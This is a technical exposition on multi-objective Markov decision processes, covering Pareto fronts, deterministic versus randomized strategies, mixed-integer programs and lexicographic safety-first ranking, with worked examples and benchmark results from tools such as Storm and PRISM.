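In the 2026 experiments, the fixed strategy budget gave the best front on 28 of 37 instances. Trying thousands of strategies with few runs each usually worked better than simulating a hundred thoroughly. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the factor by which the sampled values would have to improve to cover the true front, so 1 is perfect.

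| Model | Objectives | States | Model checking | Sampling | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deep sea treasure | 2 | 26.1 million | over 1 hour | 2.5–28 s | 1.71–3.08 |
| breakable bottles | 3 | 40.6 million | over 1 hour | 9.8–28 s | 43.5–117 |
| fruit tree | 6 | 317 | over 1 hour | 10 s–8.4 min | 1.00–1.42 |
| energy-aware scheduling | 2 | 10.7 million | 15 min | 5.6–13 s | 7.30–18.7 |
| resource gathering | 2 | 3,460 | 0.1 s | over 10 min | |

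The largest model, another fruit tree with about 2.7 billion states, took between 2.7 and 11 seconds. But the sampled front for the breakable bottles is so far below the true one that a designer could easily reject a good system. Simulation also failed on a resource gathering model that ordinary model checking solved almost instantly.

The simulations cannot rule out a better strategy. Suppose a task has 40 states with two actions each, and only one of the 2⁴⁰ strategies is both safe and useful. A sample of 10,000 strategies has about a one in 100 million chance of including it. The 32-bit numbers can represent at most one in 256 of the strategies. The results would not reveal the omission, because they cover only the strategies that were tried. Stating an upper bound would require the probability of drawing an optimal strategy, and finding that probability is essentially the original problem.

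D'Argenio and colleagues also describe a version that keeps sampling indefinitely. If it can eventually draw every deterministic memoryless strategy, its upper and lower estimates converge to a band around the true front. But the program has no test for whether it has drawn the strategies that matter, so the upper estimate has no guarantee at any particular time. A simulated front can therefore justify accepting a strategy that meets the thresholds, but not concluding that no strategy can meet them.

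### When the probabilities are wrong

Sound bounds, certificates and simulations all assume that the model's probabilities are correct. If the model has the wrong leak rate for the pump, the results may not hold for the real pump, even if they were computed with exact arithmetic.

Errors in estimated probabilities are often far larger than numerical errors. Suppose an engineer observes 1,000 pump jobs to estimate the leak probability. If the true probability is 0.0015 per job, there is a 22% chance of seeing no leaks. A record with no leaks would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with a leak probability of 0.003, or a safety probability of 0.997. Computing the safety probability to six decimal places would not help the engineer decide whether it is above 0.999.

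An interval MDP replaces each transition probability by a range. A robust strategy has to meet the thresholds for all values in the ranges, so the computation uses the least favorable ones. Suppose a dig breaks the digging machine with a probability between 0.08 and 0.12, and the designer requires a safety probability of 0.9. With the original value of 0.1, digging once and then resting gives a reward of 2 and meets the threshold exactly. If the true value is 0.12, the safety probability of this strategy is only 0.88. The best robust strategy digs once with probability 5/6 and otherwise never digs. Its safety probability is at least 0.9 throughout the range, and its reward is 1.67.

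Here the value 0.12 is the worst for both safety and reward, but in other models the worst case can differ between the two. Suppose a route gives a reward of 10 and a safety probability of 0.5 in heavy traffic, and a reward of 6 and a safety probability of 0.9 in light traffic. A strategy that takes this route can guarantee only a reward of 6 and a safety probability of 0.5. The weighted sum reward + 10 × safety is 15 in either kind of traffic, but only 11 for the guaranteed pair. A multi-objective method for uncertain models therefore has to find the worst case of each objective separately, rather than use the worst case of the weighted sum.

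More general robust MDPs can also describe probabilities that vary together, such as failure rates that all rise in cold weather. Giving each probability its own range would allow combinations that never occur, which makes the guaranteed front lower than necessary. Neither kind of model protects against an event that the designer left out. If an operator can open the pump's valve by mistake but the model has no transition for this, widening the range for leaks while the pump is running does not add one.

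## Doing without randomization: fronts for deterministic strategies

Points inside an edge of the Pareto front usually require the agent to choose at random. A designer who cannot accept randomization needs a front that covers only deterministic strategies. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) shows how to compute this front and why it is much harder to compute than the ordinary one.

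### Objections to the coin

Delgrange and colleagues give several reasons to avoid randomization. Random choices make behavior hard to reproduce, which complicates debugging. Randomized treatment rules are unpopular in medicine. Manufacturers want all their products to have the same design. Schmalz and Trevizan, in *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2024), add that aviation rules may forbid random decisions, that agents that randomize find it difficult to coordinate, and that random decisions can be hard to explain or account for. *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation* (2022), which is motivated by aircraft operations, allows only deterministic strategies for similar reasons.

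Debugging is the easiest of these problems to solve. If the program records the seed of its random number generator, an engineer can replay the same choices. But recording the seed doesn't help a patient who asks why she got one drug and the next patient got another, or a manufacturer who would have to stock spare parts for two designs.

In an example from Schmalz and Trevizan, a traveller wants to spend as little money as possible, with expected fuel and expected time each limited to 5.

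| Way to travel | Money | Fuel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| slow with probability 0.6, otherwise fast | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5 |

The random choice is the cheapest way to meet both limits on average, but every trip breaks one of them. Slow trips take too long and fast trips use too much fuel. Medium trips always meet both limits, and Schmalz and Trevizan say they would be preferable in many practical applications despite the higher price.

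Randomizing helps here only because the limits apply to averages. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies budgets that the agent must not exceed at any point in a run, and proves that some deterministic strategy then does as well as any randomized one. Every outcome of a coin toss would have to stay within the budget on its own, so the agent can just pick the best outcome.

### The detour returns to the front

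Without randomization, the courier can achieve only the value pairs of the five routes. Nothing dominates the detour any more, so the front consists of four separate points: safe, detour, middle and fast.

| Required safety probability | Highest reward with a coin | Highest reward without a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 (fast) |
| 0.51 | 9.925 | 7 (middle) |
| 0.9 | 7 | 7 (middle) |
| 0.91 | 6.7 | 5 (detour) |
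| 0.95 | 5.5 | 5 (detour) |
| 0.96 | 5.2 | 4 (safe) |
| 1 | 4 | 4 (safe) |

When the required safety probability is 0.9, the best deterministic strategy earns the same reward as the best randomized one, but at 0.51 it earns almost 3 less. The exact threshold therefore matters much more without randomization. Lowering it from 0.91 to 0.9 raises the reward from 5 to 7, but by only 0.3 when the courier can randomize.

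On a plot, the achievable pairs now form a staircase, with one step for each of the four routes. This shape is not convex, because safe and middle are both achievable but the point halfway between them, (5.5, 0.95), is not. A further percentage point of safety can also now lower the reward by less than the one before. Per unit of safety probability, the reward falls by 7.5 from fast to middle, by 40 from middle to detour, and by only 20 from detour to safe.

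No weighted sum ever selects the detour. Let u be the weight of the reward and v the weight of the safety probability, with neither negative and at least one above 0. Then

(score of safe + score of middle) / 2 = 5.5u + 0.95v ≥ 5u + 0.95v = score of detour.

If u is above 0, the inequality is strict, so safe or middle scores higher than detour. If u is 0, safe scores v and detour scores 0.95v.

As the designer raises the weight w in the score reward + w × safety probability, the courier therefore switches from the middle route directly to the safe one, at w = 30. No weight selects the detour, so to find it the designer has to set a threshold and exclude random choices.

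A simpler way to avoid randomization is to use only the vertices of the ordinary front. For long-run average costs, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) recommends the vertices and the edges between them as a sufficient summary of the front, partly because the strategies are easy to compute and implement. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, show that the strategies at neighbouring vertices almost always differ in a single state. Their algorithm solves one single-objective problem and then moves along the edges from vertex to vertex. But at a required safety probability of 0.95, the best vertex is the safe route, with a reward of 4, so the designer would miss the detour, which has a reward of 5 and also needs no randomization.

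### Memory in place of a coin

Delgrange and colleagues illustrate the effect of memory with a small MDP in which the objectives are the probabilities of reaching two targets, a circle and a square. The following transitions reproduce the values in their paper.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | α | s2 |
| s1 | β | s4 with probability 0.7, s5 with probability 0.3 |
| s2 | γ | s4 with probability 0.8, s6 with probability 0.2 |
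| s2 | δ | s3 |
| s4 | continue | s2 |

The run starts in s1. If it reaches s3, s5 or s6, it stays in that state forever. The circle states are s4 and s6, and the square state is s3.

| Strategy | Circle | Square | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| α, then always δ | 0 | 1 | neither memory nor a coin |
| β, then always δ | 0.7 | 0.7 | neither memory nor a coin |
| α, then always γ | 1 | 0 | neither memory nor a coin |
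| α, then γ once, then δ | 1 | 0.8 | memory |
| α, then γ once with probability 0.5, then δ | 0.5 | 0.9 | memory and a coin |

Action γ always reaches the circle, and with probability 0.8 the run then returns to s2, where δ would lead to the square. A memoryless strategy that chose γ the first time has to choose it again, but one bit of memory is enough to switch to δ, as with the robot that slipped.

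The front therefore depends on which strategies the designer allows. Deterministic memoryless strategies give three isolated points, (0, 1), (0.7, 0.7) and (1, 0). With memory, (1, 0.8) dominates the last two, which leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0.8). Further memory adds no points to the front, because every deterministic strategy reaches the circle with probability 0, 0.7 or 1. Combining memory with randomization fills in the line segment between these two points, including (0.5, 0.9). Randomization without memory does less well. Choosing γ with probability 0.5 on every visit to s2 gives only about (0.5, 0.83).

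In the digging machine example, a deterministic strategy with memory can earn almost as much as a randomized one when the required safety probability is 0.5. Without memory, a deterministic strategy must always rest and earns 0. With memory, it can count its digs and rest after six, which gives a safety probability of 0.53 and an expected reward of 9.37. The best randomized strategy earns 10. The random breakdowns take the place of randomized choices, but a deterministic strategy can only add risk one whole dig at a time. If the required safety probability is 0.95, even one dig is too risky, so a deterministic strategy earns 0 however much memory it has, while a randomized strategy can earn 1.

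A deterministic strategy may also need a lot of memory. In another example, Delgrange and colleagues require reaching one target with probability 0.5ᵏ and another with the remaining probability. A randomized strategy needs only a suitably biased coin, but a deterministic one has to count chance events in the environment, which takes more memory as k grows.

On a single trip, the courier has no earlier events to remember. Over many trips, though, the company could alternate between the safe and middle routes and get the same averages as by flipping a coin.

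### Why the search is hard

For any fixed number of objectives, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some general strategy meets a set of thresholds. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the same question is NP-complete for deterministic memoryless strategies, even with two objectives. Checking a proposed strategy takes polynomial time, but no known polynomial-time algorithm finds a suitable strategy whenever one exists.

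The proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. If the numbers are 3, 5, 8 and 9, which add up to 25, and the given total is 12, the first step in the corresponding MDP leads to one of four states, with probabilities 3/25, 5/25, 8/25 and 9/25. In each state, the agent chooses between "yes", which leads to target one, and "no", which leads to target two. The query requires a probability of at least 12/25 for target one and at least 13/25 for target two.

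The two probabilities always add up to 1, so a strategy must meet both thresholds exactly. A deterministic strategy chooses "yes" in some of the four states, and its probability of reaching target one is the sum of those states' numbers, divided by 25. So the query is true exactly when some of the numbers add up to 12, as 3 and 9 do.

If the total is 10, the thresholds are 10/25 and 15/25, and the answer is false for deterministic strategies because no selection adds up to 10. A randomized strategy can satisfy the query by choosing "yes" with probability 0.4 in every state. Memory doesn't help a deterministic strategy, because each run visits only one of the four states, and only once.

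There are 2ⁿ ways to select from n numbers. The models that Delgrange and colleagues tested often had more than 10^10,000 deterministic memoryless strategies.

If the number of objectives is not fixed, the question for general strategies is PSPACE-hard, because a strategy may have to remember which of many targets it has reached. It is then at least as hard as the question for deterministic memoryless strategies, which remains NP-complete.

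Subset sum is hard only when the numbers are very large, so good approximations may still be possible. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives a polynomial-time method for finding near-optimal deterministic strategies under a constraint on expected cost, provided that the rewards meet mild conditions. With several constraints, even finding a deterministic strategy that satisfies them all is NP-hard. Requirements that two probabilities be equal can be harder still. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* shows that several of them are strongly NP-hard for deterministic memoryless strategies, so they remain hard even when all the numbers are small.

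### The mixed-integer program

The linear program for the two-job machine can exclude random choices with the help of two switches, c1 and c2. A switch is 1 if the machine does that job fast and 0 if it does it slowly. The new rows are:

```
f1 <= 2 c1        s1 <= 2 (1 - c1)
f2 <= 2 c2        s2 <= 2 (1 - c2)
c1, c2 in {0, 1}
```

If c1 is 0, the expected number of fast attempts at the first job must be 0, and if c1 is 1, the expected number of slow attempts must be 0. The factor 2 is a safe upper limit because no expected count in this model can exceed 10/9. With an energy threshold of 30, the solver now returns "slow, slow" and an expected time of 6 instead of 49/11.

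This is a mixed-integer linear program because some variables must be whole numbers. In general, it has one binary variable for each action in each state, and exactly one variable per state must be 1. The problem is NP-complete, but solvers can handle many large instances.

To add memory, Delgrange and colleagues make K copies of the model, one for each memory state, and let the agent choose the next copy along with each action. A deterministic memoryless strategy in the enlarged model is a deterministic strategy with K memory states in the original one. For the two-job machine with an energy threshold of 31, the best expected time is 6 with one copy and 4.3 with two. With two copies, the machine makes one fast attempt, moves to the other copy and works slowly from then on.

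Upper limits such as the factor 2 can cause problems in larger models. Schmalz and Trevizan point out that a limit that is too low may exclude the best strategy or make a solvable query look impossible. If the limit is too high, rounding errors matter. For example, if the limit is 1,000,000 and a solver accepts 0.000001 as 0, the machine could take an action once per run on average even though that action's switch is off.

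Schmalz and Trevizan prove that an upper limit of 1/pⁿ is always high enough for a deterministic strategy that reaches the goal with probability 1, where p is the smallest positive transition probability and n is the number of non-goal states. This limit is 100 for the two-job machine, but 10²⁰ for a model with 20 non-goal states and the same p. As one alternative, they suggest a standard solver feature that allows at most one non-zero count per state and needs no upper limit.

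### End components in the program

Delgrange and colleagues also have a more general program for rewards that count only until the run reaches a target. Its variables represent the expected reward from each state instead of action counts, and in end components its equations can have wrong solutions. If the digging machine always rests, the equation for the intact state is x = 0 + x. The true value is 0, but x = 20 also satisfies the equation, so the solver could report a reward of 20 for a machine that never digs.

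The program therefore needs further switches that mark the states from which the strategy stays in such an end component forever. A marked state has value 0, and its chosen action may lead only to marked states, so the solver cannot mark a state from which the strategy leaves the component.

The solver must also not omit a required mark. To ensure this, the program sends one unit of flow into each of these end components, divided equally among its states. The flow can leave only through a marked state or a chosen action that exits the component. If the strategy stays in the component forever and no state is marked, the flow cannot leave and the program has no solution.

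*MultiGain* (2015), which extends PRISM to long-run averages, had already used whole-number variables for memoryless strategies. For long-run averages, the program must separate the states that a run keeps revisiting from those it eventually stops visiting.

To compute a whole front, the solver looks for the best weighted sum within a limited region of the plot. After it finds the courier's safe and middle routes, one remaining region contains the pairs with a reward above 4 and a safety probability above 0.9. The safe and middle routes are outside this region, so the solver returns the detour. The program then divides what is left into smaller regions and continues until each is empty or too small for the chosen precision.

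### Thirteen benchmarks

Delgrange and colleagues implemented the method in Storm, using the Gurobi solver, and tested it on 13 benchmarks from scheduling, planning and protocols. Most came in two sizes, which made 25 models. Each computation ran with eight processor cores, 16 GB of memory and a two-hour limit. With a precision of 1% of each objective's range, 22 of the 25 computations finished, but only 12 finished with a precision of 0.1%.

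| Model | Objectives | States | Time at 1% | Points at 1% | Time at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| job scheduling | 3 | 17 | 3 s | 3 | 2 s |
| job scheduling | 3 | 117 | 2,042 s | 76 | over 2 hours |
| mutual exclusion | 3 | 1,795 | over 2 hours | | over 2 hours |
| team formation | 2 | about 10,000 | 18 s | 43 | out of memory |
| team formation | 3 | about 10,000 | over 2 hours | | over 2 hours |
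| rover | 2 | about 40,000 | 258 s | 47 | 3,105 s |
| unmanned aircraft | 2 | about 400,000 | 3,546 s | 36 | over 2 hours |

The number of states does not reliably predict the running time. The job scheduling model with 117 states took about eight times as long as the rover model with 40,000. Higher precision takes much more computation because a deterministic front can have so many separate points. For the rover, the number of points rose from 47 to 472 at higher precision. A designer can stop early and use the points found so far. The smaller mutual exclusion model had 65 after two hours.

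Ordinary fronts are much faster to compute. For a team formation model of about the same size, the 2012 method took less than two seconds, even with three objectives.

Gurobi's results can contain numerical errors, so Storm uses exact arithmetic to confirm that each strategy achieves its point. The points are therefore reliable, but Gurobi may return a suboptimal strategy, which can make the computed front too low.

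In a polling system, adding a little memory made strategies noticeably better. Allowing a single change of memory state worked even better than remembering which targets the run had reached. Remembering the targets would be optimal if randomization were allowed.

Newer algorithms can answer some individual queries faster. Schmalz and Trevizan's algorithm uses optimistic estimates of the remaining cost to explore only the promising part of a model. In their experiments, it outperformed all the other planners on problems whose constraints are difficult to satisfy together. Hong and Williams's earlier algorithm, from *An anytime algorithm for constrained stochastic shortest path problems with deterministic policies* (2023), fails on these problems. Both algorithms minimize one cost under limits on the others, so tracing a front would require a separate run for each threshold. Their results therefore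 don't show whether they could compute the 13 benchmark fronts faster.

For models too large for Storm, a designer could use the sampling method of D'Argenio and colleagues and leave out the mixtures. This gives a list of deterministic strategies, though better ones may exist.

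## Safety first, weighted sum or threshold: three ways to rank the same strategies

The designer still has to choose a point on the Pareto front. One way is to use a lexicographic objective, which ranks the goals strictly. The agent optimizes the first goal and uses the second only to choose among strategies that are optimal for the first. A weighted sum instead multiplies each goal by a fixed weight and adds the results, and a threshold sets a minimum for one goal while the agent optimizes the other.

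For the courier, these rules give different answers:

| Rule | Strategy | Expected reward | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| safety first | safe | 4 | 1 |
| reward first | fast | 10 | 0.5 |
| reward + L × safety, L between 0 and 7.5 | fast | 10 | 0.5 |
| reward + L × safety, L between 7.5 and 30 | middle | 7 | 0.9 |
| reward + L × safety, L above 30 | safe | 4 | 1 |
| safety at least 0.95 | half safe, half middle | 5.5 | 0.95 |

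"Reward first" is stricter than a query for reward alone because it uses safety to break the tie between the fast and careless routes. The limits 7.5 and 30 are the rates at which reward trades against safety along the two edges of the front.

No value of L makes the threshold's answer the only strategy with the highest score. At L = 30, the safe route, the middle route and all their mixtures score 34, so a program may return any of them, with a safety probability anywhere between 0.9 and 1. A designer who wants a safety probability of exactly 0.95 therefore needs a threshold.

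The rules also behave differently when the model changes. Suppose roadworks close the safe route. The detour is now the safest route, and "safety first" selects it. No strategy now meets a threshold of 0.97, because the detour's safety probability is 0.95. With the weighted sum, a designer who had set L = 35 to get the safest route now gets the middle one, which scores 38.5 against the detour's 38.25. The weighted sum selects the detour only if L is above 40.

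### How large the weight has to be

In a finite MDP with finite expected rewards, a large enough L always gives the same result as "safety first". Let p* be the highest safety probability and r* the highest reward available at that safety probability. A strategy with reward r and a lower safety probability p scores less than the pair (r*, p*) whenever

L > (r − r*) / (p* − p).

We only need to check the deterministic memoryless strategies on the product model. There are finitely many of them, and every other strategy's pair of values is a mixture of theirs. L therefore has to exceed the largest of their ratios. For the courier, the ratios are 20 for the detour, 30 for the middle route, 12 for the fast route and about 6.7 for the careless route, so any L above 30 works.

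This limit depends on the model. In a constructed example, one strategy has a reward of 1 and a safety probability of 0.999999, and the only alternative has a reward of 100 and a safety probability of 0.999998. The weighted sum ranks the safer strategy first only if L is above 99 / 0.000001, or 99 million.

The required L can also grow exponentially with the size of the model. Suppose a machine has n backup brakes, each failing independently with probability 0.1, and breaks its invariant only if all of them fail. Skipping a check earns 1 extra reward but leaves the machine relying on these brakes, while doing the check removes the risk. Skipping then lowers the safety probability by 0.1ⁿ, so L must exceed 10ⁿ. Each additional brake adds one state to the model but multiplies the required L by ten. If a loop earns reward forever, as in the three-state model, no L is large enough.

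Very large weights cause numerical problems too. With L = 100 million, the two strategies in the constructed example score 99,999,901 and 99,999,900. A relative error of one in a million would be about 100, far more than the difference of 1. The designer could instead subtract L for each run with a violation, which gives scores of −99 and −100. But this mixes positive and negative rewards, which caused the error in the example with the fee and the bill.

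### The case for and against strict priority

In the constructed example, "safety first" gives up 99 units of reward per run to reduce the probability of a violation by one in a million. Over a million runs, it forgoes 99 million units of reward to prevent one violation on average. This may be a good trade if a violation means a burst dam, but hardly if it means a scratched bumper, and "safety first" makes the same choice in both cases.

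It makes this choice even if the difference in risk is an estimation error. If the designer knows the safety probabilities to only three decimal places, both are 1.000 and the data do not show which strategy is safer. With test runs alone, the designer would need about 12 million runs of each strategy for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. But if the designer knows the risks themselves to three significant digits, for example from tests of individual components, they are 0.00000100 and 0.00000200, and one strategy really does have twice the risk of the other.

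Strict priority can also make an agent useless. The digging machine would always rest under "safety first", even if a dig had only a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking it.

Strict priority does protect against mistakes in the reward. If someone enters a fee of 10,000 for the fast route instead of 10, a courier with L = 1,000 switches to that route, but a courier who puts safety first still takes the safe route. The designer also doesn't have to set a penalty for a violation, which may be difficult or controversial.

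The argument about imprecise probabilities is much weaker when the agent can avoid all risk. Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) show in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* that the highest achievable safety probability is 1 exactly when the agent starts in a set of safe states, each with an action that cannot lead out of the set. This condition depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. The courier's safe route therefore remains the safest whether the middle route's safety probability is 0.9 or 0.8. The model must still include every transition that can lead to a violation.

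A common compromise is to let the agent fall short of the best safety probability by a fixed amount, called the slack, and maximize the reward within that limit. With a slack of 0.05, the courier must have a safety probability of at least 0.95 and earns 5.5. The slack acts as a threshold that adjusts when the model changes. If the safe route closes, the best safety probability falls to 0.95 and the requirement to 0.9, so the courier takes the middle route, whereas no strategy would meet a fixed threshold above 0.95. As with any threshold, the best strategy may need to choose between actions at random.

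The slack should be at least as large as the uncertainty in the probabilities, but that can be too large for the application. If the designer knows the probabilities to within 0.001 and sets the slack to 0.001, the constructed example gives a reward of 100. But the same slack would also permit a strategy with about 1,000 times the lowest possible risk. If that risk is unacceptable, the designer needs better data on the probabilities.

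The slack must apply to the whole run, since small risks at each step add up. If each dig breaks the machine with probability 0.001, a slack of 0.01 per action never stops the machine from digging, but the same slack over the whole run limits it to ten digs on average.

### Deleting the actions that lower safety

To put safety first, a program can avoid weights and thresholds altogether:

1. Compute the best safety probability from every state of the product model, which records whether the run has broken the invariant.
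2. Delete every action that lowers this probability on average.
3. Maximize the expected reward using the remaining actions.

For the robot that may slip out of its lane on the way to a junction, the first two steps give:

| State | Best safety probability | Actions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0.8 | go |
| junction, no slip so far | 1 | careful |
| junction, after a slip | 0 | careful, reckless |

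If the robot hasn't slipped, a reckless turn would lower the best safety probability from 1 to 0.5, so the program deletes that turn. After a slip, the probability is already 0, so both turns remain. The third step gives the strategy "careful unless it has slipped", which has an expected reward of 3.6.

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that, for an invariant, the remaining actions allow exactly the strategies with the highest safety probability. To see why, let v(s) be the best safety probability from state s, with v(s) = 0 once the run has broken the invariant. An action remains only if the average of v over the next states equals v(s). So under any strategy that uses only these actions, the average of v after n steps is still v(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state.

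Runs that have broken the invariant contribute 0 to this average, and all other runs contribute at most 1. Therefore

Pr(no violation in the first n steps) ≥ v(s₀) for every n.

As n grows, the left-hand side approaches the safety probability of the whole run, which must therefore be at least v(s₀). No strategy can exceed v(s₀), so the two are equal. A strategy that takes a deleted action with positive probability has a safety probability below v(s₀), because no later choice can make up for the loss. This also holds for strategies with memory and randomization, so deleting the actions from the program excludes no strategy that achieves v(s₀).

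In a variant by Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, the second objective counts only runs that keep the invariant. They remove all states where v is 0 and multiply the probability of each remaining transition by v(next state) / v(current state). For the robot, the transition from the start to the junction then has probability 0.8 × 1 / 0.8 = 1, so the slip disappears from the model. The expected reward is 2, the average over runs without a violation.

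An agent may break its invariant on purpose if the cost of unsafe runs doesn't count. Strict priority removes this incentive, because the program has already deleted every action that makes a run less safe than necessary. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that their method works when the second objective is a long-run average reward, and conjecture that it works for any measurable quantity. The method takes polynomial time and needs only two calls to a model checker such as PRISM or Storm.

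### Why reaching a goal needs more care

Deleting actions in the same way is not enough when the first objective is to reach a goal. In a constructed example, a lift can either wait or go to the top floor, which always succeeds. The best probability of reaching the top is 1 before and after waiting, so the program keeps both actions. But a lift that waits forever never arrives, and if the second objective is to save energy, the third step of the algorithm would choose to wait forever.

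The proof fails here because a run can keep v positive forever without reaching its goal. Avoiding violations is enough to keep an invariant, but not to reach a goal.

*Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives*, by Chatterjee, Katoen, Weininger and Winkler, gives an example in which reaching a goal ranks first and keeping an invariant ranks second. If the agent stays in a loop forever, it keeps the invariant but never reaches the goal, so the probabilities of goal and invariant are (0, 1). If it leaves the loop, they are (1/2, 1/4), which is better under this ranking. Deleting the actions that are suboptimal for the goal does not remove the loop, because the agent can go round it once and then leave with the same probability of reaching the goal.

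The solution is to make the agent pursue the goal until it has either reached it or can no longer reach it. The program finds all states where one of these is true and requires the agent to get to one of them with probability 1. Each of these states gives a reward equal to the best safety probability from there on, so staying in the loop forever now earns nothing. The agent maximizes the expected value of this reward.

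Busatto-Gaston and colleagues avoid the problem differently. Their second objective is to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. After they rescale the probabilities, a strategy that might wait forever has an infinite expected number of steps, so this objective rules it out.

They tested this on Frozen Lake, a standard exercise in which a robot crosses slippery ice to reach a target without falling into a hole. In their main example, the strategy Storm returned to maximize the probability of reaching the target averaged 345 steps in successful runs. The ranked strategy averaged 34, with the same probability of success. Storm's strategy kept the robot circling in one part of the grid until it happened to slip out.

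The ranked strategy also looks odd near one hole. To be certain of avoiding it, the robot keeps moving up and coming back until it slips to the right by chance, rather than choosing to move right. Strict priority allows any number of extra steps if they make success more likely.

The results varied widely across 100 random 10 × 10 grids. The table shows five of the ten that Busatto-Gaston and colleagues list as representative.

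| Highest probability of reaching the target | Steps, ranked strategy | Steps, Storm's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 76 | 76 |
| 0.52 | 300 | 629 |
| 0.68 | 264 | 9,599 |
| 0.91 | 11 | 5,880 |
| 0.91 | 13 | 149,358 |

In about 90% of the grids, Storm's strategy took at least twice as many steps as the ranked one, and in 23% it took at least 1,000 times as many. Both strategies were optimal for the query given to Storm. Even a designer who cares only about safety should therefore rank a second objective, because otherwise the program can break ties arbitrarily.

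### Two queries in PRISM

A designer can also put safety first with two ordinary queries. For the robot at the junction, the first asks for the highest safety probability:

```
Pmax=? [ G "inlane" ]
```

The answer is 0.8, which becomes the threshold in a numerical query:

```
multi(R{"task"}max=? [ C ], P>=0.8 [ G "inlane" ])
```

This returns 3.6. The method works for goals as well as invariants because the threshold applies to the actual probability of success, which rules out a strategy that waits forever.

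Its weakness is rounding error. If the first query returned 0.8001, no strategy would meet the threshold in the second. Such an error can easily occur if a program computes the safety probability from the probability of a violation, as the pump example showed.

If the threshold is too low, the second query returns a strategy that is less safe than the safest one. The extra reward is the error in the threshold multiplied by the exchange rate at the safety end of the front. For the robot, this rate is 16, so a threshold of 0.7999 raises the reward only from 3.6 to 3.6016. In the constructed example, the rate is 99 million, so lowering the threshold by half a millionth raises the reward from 1 to 50.5. The resulting strategy tosses a coin and no longer puts safety first in any useful sense.

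A designer can lower the threshold by a small margin, then repeat the query with a margin ten times smaller. If the reward changes a lot, the query needs exact arithmetic. When the best safety probability is exactly 1, the designer can enter `P>=1` directly because the threshold needs no rounding.

Deleting actions has a similar problem, because the program must test whether two computed numbers are equal. A tiny error in either number may cause it to delete an action that is as safe as the best one, but if it tolerates such errors, it may keep an action that is slightly less safe.

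Storm's strict ranking applies to temporal-logic conditions, and its page on properties includes no notation for it. For ranking an invariant first and an expected reward second, the documented method in both programs is to use the two queries.

### Ranked objectives against an opponent

Chatterjee and colleagues study stochastic games, in which an opponent chooses the action in some states. These games suit systems whose surroundings may behave in the worst possible way. With several unranked goals, they are much harder to analyze than MDPs. When the paper appeared in 2020, nobody knew whether an algorithm could always decide if an agent can reach several targets with given probabilities. Whether the agent can do so can also depend on which player commits to a strategy first.

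A strict ranking removes both difficulties. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that, for goals and invariants ranked in any order, the best achievable list of probabilities is the same whichever player commits first, and that a deterministic strategy achieves it. This strategy must remember which objectives have been met or broken, which takes at most n bits for n objectives. If all target and unsafe states are final, as in the courier model, it needs no memory.

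One of their examples shows why memory is needed. An agent has to visit two targets, one more important than the other. If it goes to the more important target first, the opponent can keep it there forever, so it should visit the less important one first. On the way it passes through the same state twice and has to take a different action the second time.

For a fixed number of objectives, deciding whether the agent can achieve a given list of probabilities is in NP ∩ coNP. Both a "yes" and a "no" have a proof that a program can check in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time method for finding the answer is known. The same is true of games with a single objective, so ranking the objectives does not put the problem in a harder class. If the number of objectives can grow, the problem is PSPACE-hard.

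The algorithm solves the objectives in order of importance and deletes suboptimal actions after each one. Chatterjee and colleagues implemented it in PRISM-games, the version of PRISM for stochastic games. The table gives some of their results, including the average number of actions per state before and after the algorithm deletes actions for the first objective.

| Model | Objectives, most important first | States | Actions before | Actions after | Time, ranked | Time, each objective alone |
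|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| autonomous car | no accident, arrive | 502 | 1.56 | 1.07 | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| rescue robot | save a person, avoid damage | 400,000 | 2.52 | 1.01 | 548 s | 435 s |
| intruder | avoid an observer, get out, find an item | 1,436,404 | 2.13 | 1.51 | 281 s | 172 s |
| dice game | win, draw | 96,295 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 3 s | 2 s |

The running times are reasonable, but the number of actions left for the lower-ranked objective matters more for choosing a rule. Once the rescue robot has done everything it can to save the person, it has almost no choices left for avoiding damage to itself. The car also has few choices left for reaching its destination. In such models the lower-ranked objective has little influence, so a designer who expects a balance between the two objectives should use a threshold or allow some slack. The intruder keeps more of its choices, probably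 because the observer can detect it only from nearby, so many of its moves elsewhere are equally safe.

The computed probabilities are approximate, because the implementation uses value iteration.

### A robot that has to visit three rooms

Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, apply a strict ranking to a mobile robot in an office. The robot has to visit three rooms and must not enter a certain spot before it has finished, for example because it would block a fire exit. Each door is open with probability 0.9, so the robot may be unable to complete the task. Its objectives, in order of priority, are to

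1. maximize the probability of completing the whole task,
2. get as far as possible with the task if it cannot complete it,
3. minimize the expected time.

An automaton built from the task measures progress by tracking what the robot still has to do. The robot earns a reward whenever it moves irreversibly closer to the automaton's final state. A step counts as easier, and so earns less, if more combinations of conditions allow it.

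The order of the objectives matters a great deal. If time came first, the robot could do best by making the task impossible as soon as it could, since it would then have nothing left to do. If progress came first, the top-ranked strategy might be one that nearly always gets close to finishing but never does.

The second objective, progress, makes the robot go on to the nearest unvisited room after it finds a closed door. At that point every strategy has probability 0 of completing the task, so without the progress objective the quickest choice would be to give up.

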